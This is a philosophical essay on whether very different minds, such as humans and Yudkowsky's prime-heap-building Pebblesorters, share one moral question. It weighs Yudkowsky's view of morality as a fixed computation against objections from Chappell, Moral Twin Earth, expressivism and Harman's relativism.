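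Minds that aren't copies of each other can also gain from cooperation. Suppose that a human and a Pebblesorter meet regularly, and each can either respect the other's projects or raid them. Each scores outcomes by its own values, so the human's points stand for children's lives and the Pebblesorter's for prime heaps. (The numbers are made up for illustration.) If both respect, each gets 3 points. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, the raider gets 5 and the victim gets 0. After every meeting there is a probability *d* that they will meet again, and each has warned that a single raid will end the peace for good. Keeping the peace is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Raiding now is worth 5, plus 1 point at every later meeting. So it pays to keep the peace when

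3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. If they are at least as likely as not to meet again, both do best by leaving each other alone. They might even agree that the Pebblesorter will pull human toddlers off railway tracks and that humans will stop kicking over heaps.

This is the strongest argument for expecting very different minds to end up with something like a common morality. It doesn't depend on moral truths or shared feelings, and it would give almost any mind with goals a reason to keep promises and avoid pointless fights. Moorhouse and MacAskill also place more hope in bargains than in convergence. They imagine a majority with ordinary values turning the Milky Way into its idea of utopia while a utilitarian minority takes all the other galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants without persuading the other.

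The calculation works whatever the points stand for, so it can produce agreed rules of conduct between minds that share no final values. But the rules last only as long as keeping them is advantageous. If *d* drops to 0.3, keeping the peace is worth about 4.3 points to the Pebblesorter and raiding is worth about 5.4, so it will raid. A human who loves children would keep rescuing them even if she never expected to see a Pebblesorter again. Minds that value different things can also make threats. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat many of them to extort money from someone who does.

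David Gauthier tried to answer part of this worry in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if other people can partly see what sort of person you are, you do better by becoming someone who keeps her agreements without working out each time whether to break them. A Pebblesorter might alter itself in this way to win the humans' trust. The two sides could even agree to rewrite themselves so that both pursued the same mixture of children's welfare and prime heaps. They would then share final values, but the mixture would depend on how strong each side was when they bargained. A weaker Pebblesorter would get fewer heaps, and other pairs of minds would agree on other mixtures.

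Bargains also protect only those who have something to offer, or someone to bargain for them. Gauthier accepted that his theory left out animals, which can't enter into agreements, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that chickens can't organise a strike. The toddler on the track has nothing that a Pebblesorter wants. If its parents are party to the agreement, the Pebblesorter will pull it to safety, but if the child is an orphan and nobody else has bargained for its protection, the Pebblesorter has no reason to leave its heap.

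## When humans and aliens ask what is right, are they asking the same question?

Yudkowsky thinks a Pebblesorter that stays with its heap while an orphan dies on the track isn't making a moral mistake, because it never asked what was right. It asked a different question, which it may have answered correctly.

### Correct heaps

The Pebblesorters come from *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a fable Yudkowsky published in 2008. They think nothing matters except building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, and they eat, mate and trade only so that they can do more sorting. But they can't say what makes a heap correct. Early Pebblesorters built small heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a great leader named Biko built a heap of 91, and his admirers copied it. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to suspect that 91 was incorrect, and eventually they scattered every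 heap of that size, including Biko's original. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19, and the country that had favoured heaps of 1,957 reluctantly agreed to stop building them.

Yudkowsky never mentions prime numbers in the story, and one reader missed the pattern until someone else's comment revealed it. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Biko was wrong because 91 = 7 × 13, and the philosopher's two heaps were persuasive because 19 × 103 = 1,957. The Pebblesorters could have saved nearly all of Biko's gemstone heap by removing two stones, since 89 and 2 are both prime.

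Yudkowsky later called what the Pebblesorters aim at "p-right". A heap of 38 is p-wrong, because 38 = 2 × 19. Splitting it into two heaps of 19 is p-right, and so is splitting it into 7 and 31, but no other pair of heaps would do. Questions about what is p-right have definite answers, though some are very hard to find. For example, mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that the Pebblesorters could split every even heap of more than two pebbles into two correct ones.

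### A reasoner that knows both answers

Imagine a reasoner that knows every fact about the world and every truth of logic and arithmetic. It could tell us whether any act is right, and also whether it is p-right:

| The act | Is it right? | Is it p-right? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 | It doesn't matter either way | Yes |
| Adding a pebble to a heap of seven | It doesn't matter either way | No, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 |
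| Scattering a heap of seven to reach the toddler in time | Yes | No |
| Pulling the toddler off the track just before she kicks over a heap of 23 | Yes | Yes |

The reasoner can accept every entry without contradicting itself. Calling an act right but not p-right is like calling 9 odd but not prime.

The table doesn't show what the reasoner will do when a heap of seven stands between it and the toddler. It could ask which standard it should follow, but the answer depends on which standard it uses to judge. It should do what is right, and it p-should do what is p-right. It could then ask what it should *really* do, but Yudkowsky argues in his 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged* that "really" must also refer to some standard for the question to have an answer. Writing that standard out would only add another column to the table. So even a reasoner that knew everything would need something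 besides knowledge, such as a final value or a mechanism that made it act on one of the columns.

Someone who thinks there is a single question about what to do will object that "do what is right" and "do what is p-right" are rival answers to it, and that the table omits that question. Yudkowsky rejects this objection because of what he thinks "right" means.

### Morality as a computation

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky asks what the word "right" stands for. For a simple machine that saves children, "should" stands for just "leads to the child living". For a human, he thinks, "right" stands for an enormous set of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The set also includes arguments the person has never heard but would find persuasive. He calls the whole thing a computation, a procedure that takes in a situation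 and returns a verdict.

People use this computation all the time, but nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky compares it to a brain that automatically notices the remainder when you divide a number of objects by five. To someone with this brain, 17 apples and 2 apples would look alike because both leave a remainder of 2, although she might not know why they looked alike or even be able to count. You couldn't see the remainder under a microscope, but she would be right that the two groups share it, and wrong if she said the same of 17 apples and 3. Yudkowsky thinks a moral judgment can likewise be true even though no physical object is labeled "right".

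In Yudkowsky's account, thinking that something is right doesn't make it right. Whether Alice is attractive depends on whose taste we use, so we can treat attractiveness as a function with two inputs, a judge and a person. If we always use Bob's taste, the only input is the person. Yudkowsky similarly treats "right" as a function with one input, the situation, because he uses the word for the computation his brain performs now. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped write, expresses the idea in terms of reflection. To ask what is right is to ask where our current way of making decisions would lead if, for instance, we knew more.

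This account also gives Yudkowsky an answer to G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that "good" can't mean the same as any natural property. Whatever property we propose, Moore said, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. But a Pebblesorter who learned that every correct heap so far had been prime could sensibly ask whether prime heaps really are correct, because he doesn't know what his own mind is computing. The question would feel open to him even if "correct" had meant "prime" all along. Yudkowsky thinks humans are in the same position, except that their formula is far longer. This explains why the question feels open to people who can't recognise their own morality when it is written down, but it doesn't show that the question would feel closed to someone who could, since she might still wonder whether to follow it.

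Yudkowsky claims that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, objected that logic needs axioms, and that the axioms of morality come from the biology of social animals like us. A commenter suggested that they disagree less than Pigliucci thought, since Yudkowsky can say that biology explains why humans care about the moral computation and not one about paperclips. This seems right, because an accident of evolution may explain why the Pebblesorters care about primes without affecting whether 91 is prime.

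### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Chappell asked in 2008 how two people could disagree about morality on Yudkowsky's account. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's word "wrong" refers to Bob's morality, he is saying only that his morality forbids abortion, and Sally can agree with that. Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must be describing something other than morality.

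Yudkowsky replied that Bob may not know what his own morality forbids. A short set of instructions can have consequences that nobody could foresee by reading it. One Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, has only a dozen instructions, but before it stops it will have printed the digit 1 about 4.64 × 10^1439 times, which is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bob's morality is like the instructions, and what he now believes about abortion is only his guess at the output. He could go wrong in several ways. (The examples in the last column are added here for comparison.)

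| The mistake | How Bob might make it | How a Pebblesorter might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a fact wrong | He thinks fetuses are aware of the outside world | He counts 24 pebbles as 23 |
| Adopting a bad general rule | He is confused about consciousness, and so accepts a rule about who counts as a person that he would otherwise reject | He thinks odd heaps are correct because 3, 5 and 7 are |
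| Giving weight to something he thinks should have none | He no longer trusts his Christian upbringing as a guide, but without his noticing, it still tips the balance | He no longer trusts Biko's judgment, but 91 still looks correct to him because he grew up among heaps of 91 |
| Misunderstanding what makes things right | He thinks God's commands determine what is right, and that God forbids abortion in the Bible | He thinks a heap is correct because Biko said so |

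Correcting Bob's mistakes about the facts might change only his views about means, but correcting his other mistakes could change what he says he values for its own sake. Yudkowsky can therefore allow that people can be wrong about final values too, and can make progress on them.

Yudkowsky thinks two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and it is possible to be mistaken about it. Let B and S be Bob's and Sally's moralities, fully worked out, so that each gives a verdict of "wrong" or "permissible" on any act. Bob claims that B(abortion) = wrong, and Sally claims that S(abortion) = permissible. If B and S give the same verdict on abortion, exactly one of the two people is mistaken, and Bob and Sally are each in effect telling the other, "You would change your mind if you knew everything and had heard every argument." If the verdicts differ, Bob and Sally may both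 be telling the truth, or they may both be mistaken, in which case enough reflection would lead them to swap sides.

Neither of them can work out B or S in full, so they can't be sure they are disagreeing. Yudkowsky thinks they should presume they are disagreeing, because humans have similar brains and respond to similar arguments. Their moralities only need to be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion.

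We can't presume that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer are asking the same question. These are imaginary machines, one of which tries to fill the universe with as many paperclips as possible, and the other with as many pencils. Both might know exactly how many paperclips or pencils a ton of raw material would yield. They would then have no beliefs to argue about, although they might fight over the material. Yudkowsky says that such machines don't disagree about anything and are just different processes. He warns against saying this about other people, and thinks that even a psychopath might share our question if, fully informed, he would choose to take a cure.

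Yudkowsky gives a similar analysis of fairness in *By Which It May Be Judged*. Three people find a pie in the woods at the same moment, and one wants all of it and says that would be fair. He may have misapplied a shared idea of fairness, as if he had made a mistake in long division. He may have a fact wrong, such as how many pies there are. Or he may mean something else by "fair", in which case the three want different things.

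This is a good answer to the objection that Bob can't be wrong about what his own morality forbids. But it doesn't answer a later version of Chappell's objection. He imagined Bob arguing with someone who supports abortion as stubbornly as Bob opposes it, where no further information would change either person's mind. Yudkowsky has to say that these two don't really disagree. Chappell thinks they plainly do, because a person can share our concept of morality while disagreeing with us even about its most basic principles.

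Chappell also explained how Yudkowsky's account produces this result. When Yudkowsky calls an act right, he means roughly that it promotes certain things, such as life and happiness, and he isn't talking about himself. But his word refers to those things because he would value them on reflection. If he had a serial killer's final values instead, his sentence "Murder is right" would be true, though it would belong to a slightly different language. Yudkowsky has resisted descriptions like this, saying that he cares about fairness or rightness itself, not about how words get attached to it. That is reasonable, but the killer's word would still refer to something else, so the killer and an ordinary person would still be talking past each other.

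In his original reply, Yudkowsky said that he too believed in moral disagreement, but that Chappell couldn't treat it as beyond question before anyone had explained what it was. Another reader asked Chappell how a disagreement that nothing could resolve differs from two people talking about different things. Chappell's objection depends on a good answer to that question.

### Two planets

A reader of *The Meaning of Right* wondered what would happen if Bob's computation amounted to satisfying as many preferences as possible, while Sally's amounted to Kant's test of following only rules that every rational agent could will. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had described two planets that differed in this way in the early 1990s.

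They adapted a story by Hilary Putnam about a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but another compound, which Putnam called XYZ. If you say that water is H₂O and your twin says that water is not H₂O, you are not disagreeing, because each of you uses "water" to refer to the liquid in your own planet's lakes.

Horgan and Timmons argued against naturalist moral realists such as Richard Boyd, who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, and that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word. Suppose that on Earth this property is producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to Kant's moral law. People on both planets use "right" to praise and blame and to decide what to do. Now suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five others,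 and that this would produce the most happiness. We say it would be right, and our twins say it wouldn't. Most people feel that we and the twins disagree. But on Boyd's theory, each side is saying something true about a different property. As Rubin explains in *On Two Responses to Moral Twin Earth* (2013), if the two words have different contents, the two sentences don't conflict, and the theory wrongly implies that the speakers have no substantive disagreement.

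Horgan and Timmons expected that they could build a twin planet for any naturalist theory of what moral words refer to. According to Väyrynen in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think their objection is fatal to every version of naturalist realism it applies to, but Väyrynen disagrees.

Yudkowsky ties "right" to what people would conclude after hearing every argument, whereas Boyd ties it to what regulates their use of the word now. This difference helps Yudkowsky only if people on the two planets would eventually reach the same conclusions. If they wouldn't, he has to say that we and our twins are talking past each other.

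One reply is that humans and aliens are asking the same question, because moral words refer to whatever would guide an idealised version of our practices, and all possible agents would agree once idealised. *Moral Twin Earth* (Chappell, 2011) credits this reply to David Merli and describes it as perhaps the naturalist's most promising move. Chappell objects that if idealising people only makes them informed and consistent, it won't bring them all to agree, as the coherent Caligula suggests. If it also gives them the correct values, the naturalist has to say which planet already has those values, and no natural fact seems to favour ours over the aliens'. Yudkowsky could not use this reply, since he denies that all minds would converge.

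He could instead deny that the intuition is reliable. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk it in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The intuition may mislead us because we picture our twins as being like the Kantians and utilitarians we know on Earth, who argue with one another and occasionally change sides. Our twins also agree with us about most things, including the toddler. Yudkowsky can say that we naturally assume such similar people are asking our question, as Bob and Sally assume of each other, and that we forget to drop this assumption when we read that no argument would ever bring us to agree. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli likewise argues that Horgan and Timmons leave too much out of their example, and that it loses its intuitive force once we fill in the details.

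But people can seem to disagree even when they have much less in common. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his phrasebook which of their words means "good". He uses it for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use it for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. Hare thought that they do disagree, because both use the word to commend people. If the word only described a kind of person, the phrasebook would be wrong, and the missionary and the cannibals could agree about who fits which description.

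### Disagreeing about what to do

On Hare's explanation, the missionary and the cannibals can disagree without disputing a fact. Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends choosing a restaurant may both know what each place serves and how loud the music is, and still disagree about where to go.

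Not every clash of attitudes is a disagreement. Two passengers who both want the last seat on a train are in conflict, but they may agree that someone in their position should try to get it. Two thermostats in one room, set to different temperatures, will work against each other without disagreeing about anything. A reader once told Yudkowsky that humans and Pebblesorters must disagree about something, since they fight over the universe they share. Yudkowsky rightly denied that conflict is enough for disagreement. He answered that game theorists call such conflicts games, and asked what a human could be said to disagree with natural selection about.

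Allan Gibbard gave a more careful account in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On his view, judging that an act is the thing to do in a situation is, roughly, planning to do it if one is ever in that situation. We can make such plans even for situations we will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, with his beliefs and ambitions. Two people disagree in plan when no single mind could coherently adopt both of their plans. The passengers don't disagree in this sense, because each can accept "if you want the last seat, try to get it" for both of them. But a human plans to scatter a heap of seven if that is the only way to reach a toddler in time, and a Pebblesorter plans to leave the heap alone. They would disagree even if they lived in different galaxies and never met.

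Expressivists can therefore explain why we seem to disagree with our twins about the surgeon. We plan to operate and they plan not to, so we would still disagree about what to do even if both sides knew all the same facts. Horgan and Timmons hold a view of this general kind.

As a compromise, Merli suggests that realists could keep their naturalist account of moral judgments and become expressivists only about the last "ought" before action. The idea fits the Pebblesorters well. "It is right to scatter the heap" and "it is p-wrong to scatter the heap" would both be true, as Yudkowsky says. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree on both and still disagree about whether to scatter the heap. This also explains what seemed to be missing from the reasoner's table. The reasoner had all the facts but hadn't decided what to do.

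Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this and say that he doesn't use the word "disagreement" for a difference in plans. His dispute with the expressivist would then be partly about a word. But the choice of word can mislead us about the Pebblesorters. They have philosophers and heated debates, they regret their ancestors' mistakes, and they believe that sorting pebbles is the only thing that *justifies* eating or having children. They are much more like Hare's cannibals than like a paperclip maximizer, which may be little more than an elaborate thermostat, with no view about what anyone else should do.

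On the expressivist view, a human who tells a Pebblesorter that it shouldn't leave the toddler is rejecting its plan, and the Pebblesorter can't dismiss the objection by saying that "shouldn't" is just a human word. It may agree, as an anthropologist might, that leaving the child is wrong by human standards, but this doesn't commit it to a view about what to do. If it sincerely concludes that rescuing the child is the thing to do, it thereby plans to rescue the child. But nothing guarantees that it will reach that conclusion, even if it knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The two can therefore disagree about what to do, but expressivism doesn't give them a way to settle the disagreement.

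### One property for both words

Realists can instead explain the disagreement by saying that both words refer to the same property and that somebody is wrong about which acts have it. Similarly, people who once thought water was an element were talking about the same stuff as modern chemists, but were mistaken about it.

A realist who says this has to explain how words that people apply so differently could refer to one property. Ralph Wedgwood proposed in 2001 that what a moral word refers to depends on its role in practical reasoning. If our word and the twins' word both settle what to do, both refer to whatever property makes that decision correct. Other realists use David Lewis's idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they mark real divisions in the world. This would explain why "green" means green rather than "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards",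 even though both descriptions fit everything people have ever called "green". If rightness marks a real division too, the words on both planets may refer to it even though neither population uses its word perfectly.

This is fairly plausible for the twins, who share most of our moral opinions, but harder to believe about the Pebblesorters. Davidson argued that somebody with no true beliefs about beavers isn't talking about beavers, and the same reasoning applies here. If "correct" in the Pebblesorters' language means "prime", then most of their firm opinions are true, and we can see why a heap of 19 and a heap of 103 ended a war. If it means "right", then almost everything they believe about it is false, including the things they are surest of. Wedgwood's approach has an answer, because it interprets the word by what the Pebblesorters do with it, not by how many of their beliefs come out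 true. A people could devote their lives to a god who doesn't exist, be wrong about nearly everything that matters, and still be asking how to live.

Realists also have a strong motive for insisting on this answer. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers communities whose words guide action just as ours do but refer to different properties. If such communities are possible, a realist can prove that rescuing the toddler is right without showing that the world itself favours rescuing her, since the Pebblesorters can equally prove that it is p-wrong. The moral facts would then be one column of the reasoner's table, with no more authority over the reasoner than any other. To avoid this, the realist has to say that all words with the same role in deciding what to do refer to the same thing. That may be true, but wanting moral facts to have this authority isn't evidence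 that words work this way.

If the realist is right, the Pebblesorter beside the track is asking the same question we are, and "P-right" is a bad translation of its word. The Pebblesorter has a false belief about what to do, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it correctly answered a different question. But if a Pebblesorter can be certain and still completely wrong about what is right, so can a human, and a realist who runs through the heap to save the toddler has to admit that the heap might have mattered more.

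## Does this make human morality arbitrary?

Yudkowsky doesn't have to admit that the heap might have mattered more than the toddler, because he thinks the Pebblesorter was never asking what matters. Many of his readers thought this view made morality arbitrary. They reasoned that if humans care about children, Pebblesorters care about primes, and no argument could persuade either side to switch, then rescuing the toddler starts to look like a local custom. Yudkowsky replied in August 2008 that human morality isn't arbitrary at all, and that he is not a moral relativist, "not even in the slightest".

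### A suspiciously exact number

Yudkowsky thinks that things generally seem arbitrary to us when we expect them to come with a justification and can't find it. Suppose someone tells you that the probability of life on Mars is 6.203 × 10⁻²³. You would probably call this number arbitrary, though you might not have said so about "less than 1%". You would expect four significant digits to come from a detailed calculation, and you haven't heard one.

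Yudkowsky also explains justification psychologically. One thought justifies another, for a particular mind, if accepting the first leads that mind to adopt the second or hold it more strongly. This definition includes bad justifications, such as a gambler's dream that a horse would win. But we can ask whether dreams are a good guide to horse races, and we will answer using other standards we already have. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular, as he does for reasoning in general.

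Minds that accept different justifications will find different things arbitrary. A human would think that a life spent sorting pebbles into prime heaps needs a justification and has none. But a Pebblesorter would consider it enough justification for splitting a heap of 38 in two that 19 is a correct number and 38 isn't.

### Dennis wants the whole pie

In one version of Yudkowsky's story of the pie in the woods, there are five people, and one of them, Dennis, insists that fairness requires giving him the whole pie. Yudkowsky says that Dennis's fair share is one fifth, whether or not Dennis can be persuaded of it. Dennis may then say that the fair *procedure* is to let him decide. But a fair way of choosing a procedure wouldn't favour Dennis either, and Yudkowsky thinks that however many times Dennis moves the argument up a level, he will never reach one where fairness requires the others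 to give in.

Yudkowsky objects to the view that "fair" just means whatever everyone can be convinced is fair, because it doesn't specify what people would be convinced of. If you told five people that "xyblz" means whatever everyone can be convinced is xyblz, they wouldn't know what to argue about. One reader replied that you could teach a child the word "red" by pointing to whatever everyone calls red. That works, but only because the people who call things red are already responding to their colour, so agreement can be good evidence of what a word means without defining it.

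Other readers doubted that equal slices are fair. Perhaps a bigger person should get more, or a hungrier one, or whoever spotted the pie. One reader, who worked on the design of auctions and similar schemes, proposed that a division is fair if everybody gains equally from it. As a made-up example, suppose the whole pie is worth 10 coins to Dennis and at most 5 to anyone else. Dennis could take the pie and pay each of the other four 2 coins. He would gain 10 − (4 × 2) = 2 coins, the same as everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that there are cleverer methods than equal slices, but thought the main attraction of equal slices was that they give people less to argue about. None of these methods gives Dennis the whole pie for nothing, so "fair" can rule out his claim even if it is vague about the exact shares.

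A more serious complaint was that it isn't fair to impose any division on Dennis without his consent. But if fairness required everyone's consent, the most stubborn person could always hold out for more, and people who can't bargain, such as toddlers, would have no claim to fairness.

Yudkowsky also invents Dennis's opposite, Sinned, who can never be persuaded that morality is arbitrary. If one holdout were enough to make a claim arbitrary, the claim that morality is arbitrary would be arbitrary too.

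### Better, or better by human standards?

Dennis could admit that one fifth is his fair share and still ask why anybody should be fair. To answer him, Yudkowsky turns to natural selection, which favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. As a result, old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out, and dying gazelles feel pain that no longer serves any purpose. A reader pointed out that a gazelle whose pain switches off is harder to build than one that always feels it. Yudkowsky uses his own moral judgment to decide whether people should do what is good or what spreads their genes, and concludes that they should do what is good.

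He argues the same way about the Pebblesorters. He says that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, and that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans because Pebblesorters care about heaps. Both species can accept both statements, and so could the all-knowing reasoner.

Yudkowsky does not use "better" here as short for "better by human standards". The two meanings would differ if human standards changed. Suppose that everyone took a pill that made them love prime heaps and nothing else.

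| The claim | With human values as they are | After everyone has taken the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People living at the time would, on reflection, approve of rescuing the toddler | True | False |
| Rescuing the toddler is right, in the sense we now give the word | True | True |

Someone who thought rescue was right *because* humans approve of it would expect the two rows to match. A reader gave the example of a toddler in the path of a rolling boulder. Anyone deciding whether to help would think about what will happen to the child, rather than choosing the toddler over the boulder because that is the human option.

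Yudkowsky grants that humans are lucky to care about what is right. He calls this a moral miracle but not a causal one, because evolution explains how it came about. So if "arbitrary" only means that history could have gone differently, human morality is arbitrary, but so is our ability to do arithmetic.

### The same speech with a "p" in front

Readers soon noticed that a Pebblesorter could give the same speech. It would say that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, that it chose prime heaps because they are p-right and not because Pebblesorters like them, and that its values are not p-arbitrary. One reader complained that the argument works just as well if you replace the human words with the Pebblesorters' words throughout. He thought that any view with this feature deserved to be called relativism. Another suggested putting an "h", for "human", in front of the human words. "I choose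 this because it is right" sounds like a reason, but with "h-right" it sounds much more like "I choose this because I am human".

Yudkowsky agrees that Pebblesorters will p-justify their lives as confidently as humans justify theirs, that they needn't be making any mistake, and that no argument would persuade every mind to take one side. But he denies that this makes the two sides equally good. "Equally good" is a phrase about goodness, and pebble heaps don't contribute to goodness. The Pebblesorter's speech is about something other than goodness, so it doesn't compete with the human justification.

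One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that calling him a relativist about morality because a Pebblesorter might care about primes instead is like calling him a relativist about *primes* because a human might care about morality instead. Humans are indifferent to pebbles, but nobody would conclude that "19 is prime" is only relatively true. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he was glad that somebody understood.

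This argument deals with the charge of arbitrariness, but it wouldn't help the all-knowing reasoner choose between the two standards. It also doesn't help a human who isn't sure that Yudkowsky is right about what "right" means. If humans and Pebblesorters are asking a single question about what to do, as many realists and expressivists think, then the symmetry is worrying, because both speakers express complete confidence and at least one of them has the wrong answer.

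One reader proposed breaking the symmetry by valuing the things any agent needs whatever its goals, such as knowledge and resources, because only one set of values would fit that description. Someone replied that even these aren't useful for every goal in every situation. Yudkowsky objected that being useful for everything doesn't make a thing worth having for its own sake. A Pebblesorter and a human both need energy, but it would be odd for either to give up what it wants the energy for.

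Another reader thought morality is supposed to settle conflicts between groups with different interests. If it can't do that for humans and Pebblesorters, he said, whoever has the bigger guns will win. He may be right about who would win. But if Dennis were the strongest of the five people in the woods, he could take the whole pie, and his strength wouldn't make that fair.

### Harman's frames of reference

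Gilbert Harman, who imagined the successful criminal that troubled Smith, held a view that looks much like Yudkowsky's and was happy to call it relativism. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he argues that an act is right or wrong only in relation to some moral framework, never right or wrong "period". By a moral framework he means a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow. He compares this to Einstein's physics, in which whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference.

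Suppose Jack has a vegetarian framework and says that eating meat is wrong, while Jill has a different one and says that it isn't. Harman counts both statements as true. He denies that this makes eating meat both wrong and not wrong, because we can't separate a statement from its speaker's framework. Similarly, if Jack truthfully says "I am sick", it doesn't follow that Harman is sick.

Yudkowsky would handle Jack and Jill differently, as a reader's example of a spaceship shows. If the ship travels at about 98% of the speed of light, its clock will count about one year while an observer on Earth measures five. On Harman's approach, "how long has it been?" has no answer until you choose a frame of reference. On Yudkowsky's, "year" would mean a year as measured on Earth, so the answer would be five for everyone, and the traveller's clock would be measuring "s-years". The reader offered this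 as a criticism, since by that method nobody could be a relativist about anything. It is certainly a reason not to read too much into Yudkowsky's denial of relativism, because he and Harman can agree about every clock, and about what every mind would do, and still disagree about what the word refers to.

They also differ over whom they can accuse of doing wrong. In *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman assumes that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. He asked his students whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians who landed on Earth to harm people, if the Martians didn't care about people and had no reason at all to refrain. Some students said no. Others said yes, but took it back when Harman reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group insisted that the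 Martians must have a *moral* reason, and had thought Harman was ruling out only reasons of self-interest. Harman took this last answer as a strong sign that a student was not a relativist.

Yudkowsky doesn't quite fit any of the three. He told a reader that the standard of goodness applies to all intelligent beings, but that some of them won't apply it to themselves. So he can say that the Martians ought to spare us even if nothing they care about would lead them to.

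| The question | Harman | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong, period, to leave the toddler on the track? | No act is wrong except in relation to a framework | Yes, because "wrong" already refers to one fixed standard |
| A Pebblesorter uses its own word to call leaving the toddler "right". Is that true? | Yes, if its framework permits it | Perhaps, but it is a truth about what is p-right |
| Is it wrong of the Pebblesorter to leave the toddler, if it has no reason to care? | No | Yes |
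| Must the Pebblesorter have made a mistake of fact or logic? | No | No |

The disagreement in the third row is the hardest to dismiss as a quarrel over words. Harman has a point, since a flood that drowns a child is terrible but hasn't done anything wrong. If nothing we could say would give the Pebblesorter a reason to act, blaming it may be as pointless as blaming a river. But unlike a river, a Pebblesorter understands exactly what it is letting happen. Most people would want to criticize the Pebblesorter, not just call the outcome unfortunate.

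In *Moral relativism is moral realism* (2015), Harman gave up formulating relativism as a claim about the logical form of moral judgments. He instead called it a version of moral realism, on which moralities are real in much the way that languages are. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky, who also thinks there are plain facts about what each standard requires. But Yudkowsky thinks human morality is better than pebble sorting, whereas English speakers don't normally think English is better than Japanese, even if they find it easier.

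### The psychopath's pill

So far "we" has meant humans, as though they all used one standard, which Harman doubted. He thought the typical Hopi, as Brandt described them, did not accept as strong a rule against hurting animals as the typical middle-class American did, and that neither was ignorant or irrational. He also believed that some real professional criminals, much like his imagined one, kill for gain without any mistake in their reasoning. He admitted that some people would find these examples obvious and others wouldn't, and he didn't try to prove them.

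Yudkowsky says that two people share a moral frame of reference when their moral words refer to the same question, so that each could show the other to be mistaken by standards they both hold. For the hardest case, a psychopath, he proposes a test using a hypothetical pill that restores concern for other people. If a fully informed psychopath would choose to take it, he is still in our frame. Yudkowsky says he himself would take the pill if told that his own ability to care about others was damaged. A fully informed psychopath who refused it might be beyond the reach of moral argument.

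The test has to rule out other motives for taking the pill. A psychopath might take it to get out of prison, and a Pebblesorter would take it for enough pebbles, but that wouldn't mean either of them shared our question. To show that he did, the psychopath would have to take it with nothing else to gain, because he thought it was bad to be indifferent to other people. Even then, a refusal is hard to interpret. Most of us would refuse a pill that made us indifferent to children, and we would be right to, although it would save us a lot of worry. The psychopath may think a pill that restored his concern for others would be just as bad.

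Two people can also share a frame only partly. They could agree about toddlers on railway tracks but disagree about animals. A reader compared this to health. One person may care more about diet and another about exercise, but they still agree that nearly everything you could do to a body would make it less healthy.

Yudkowsky is optimistic about how far the overlap goes. When a reader said he would build a future only on the values of people with an outlook fairly close to his own, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine Archimedes making the same choice. Archimedes, living in Syracuse under Roman siege, would have been sure that the fate of humanity depended on which city's philosophy won. Hardly anyone today could say what the two cities disagreed about. This is a good reason to be modest about one's own quarrels, but people can forget a disagreement without resolving it.

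### What sixty societies praise

Relativists often begin their case with how differently people have lived. *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, an excerpt from the philosopher David Velleman on LibreTexts, bases the case on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be valid for everyone. Velleman doesn't claim that these observations prove relativism.

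Anthropologists have measured how much the norms have in common. The best-known attempt is a 2019 study by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They started from the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would think seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They then found about 3,500 relevant paragraphs in ethnographic records of 60 societies, which an archive had selected because they were well documented and culturally distinct.

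In 962 cases, the records showed whether people thought one of the seven behaviours good or bad. They thought it good in 961. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired those who stole openly, because it showed they weren't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

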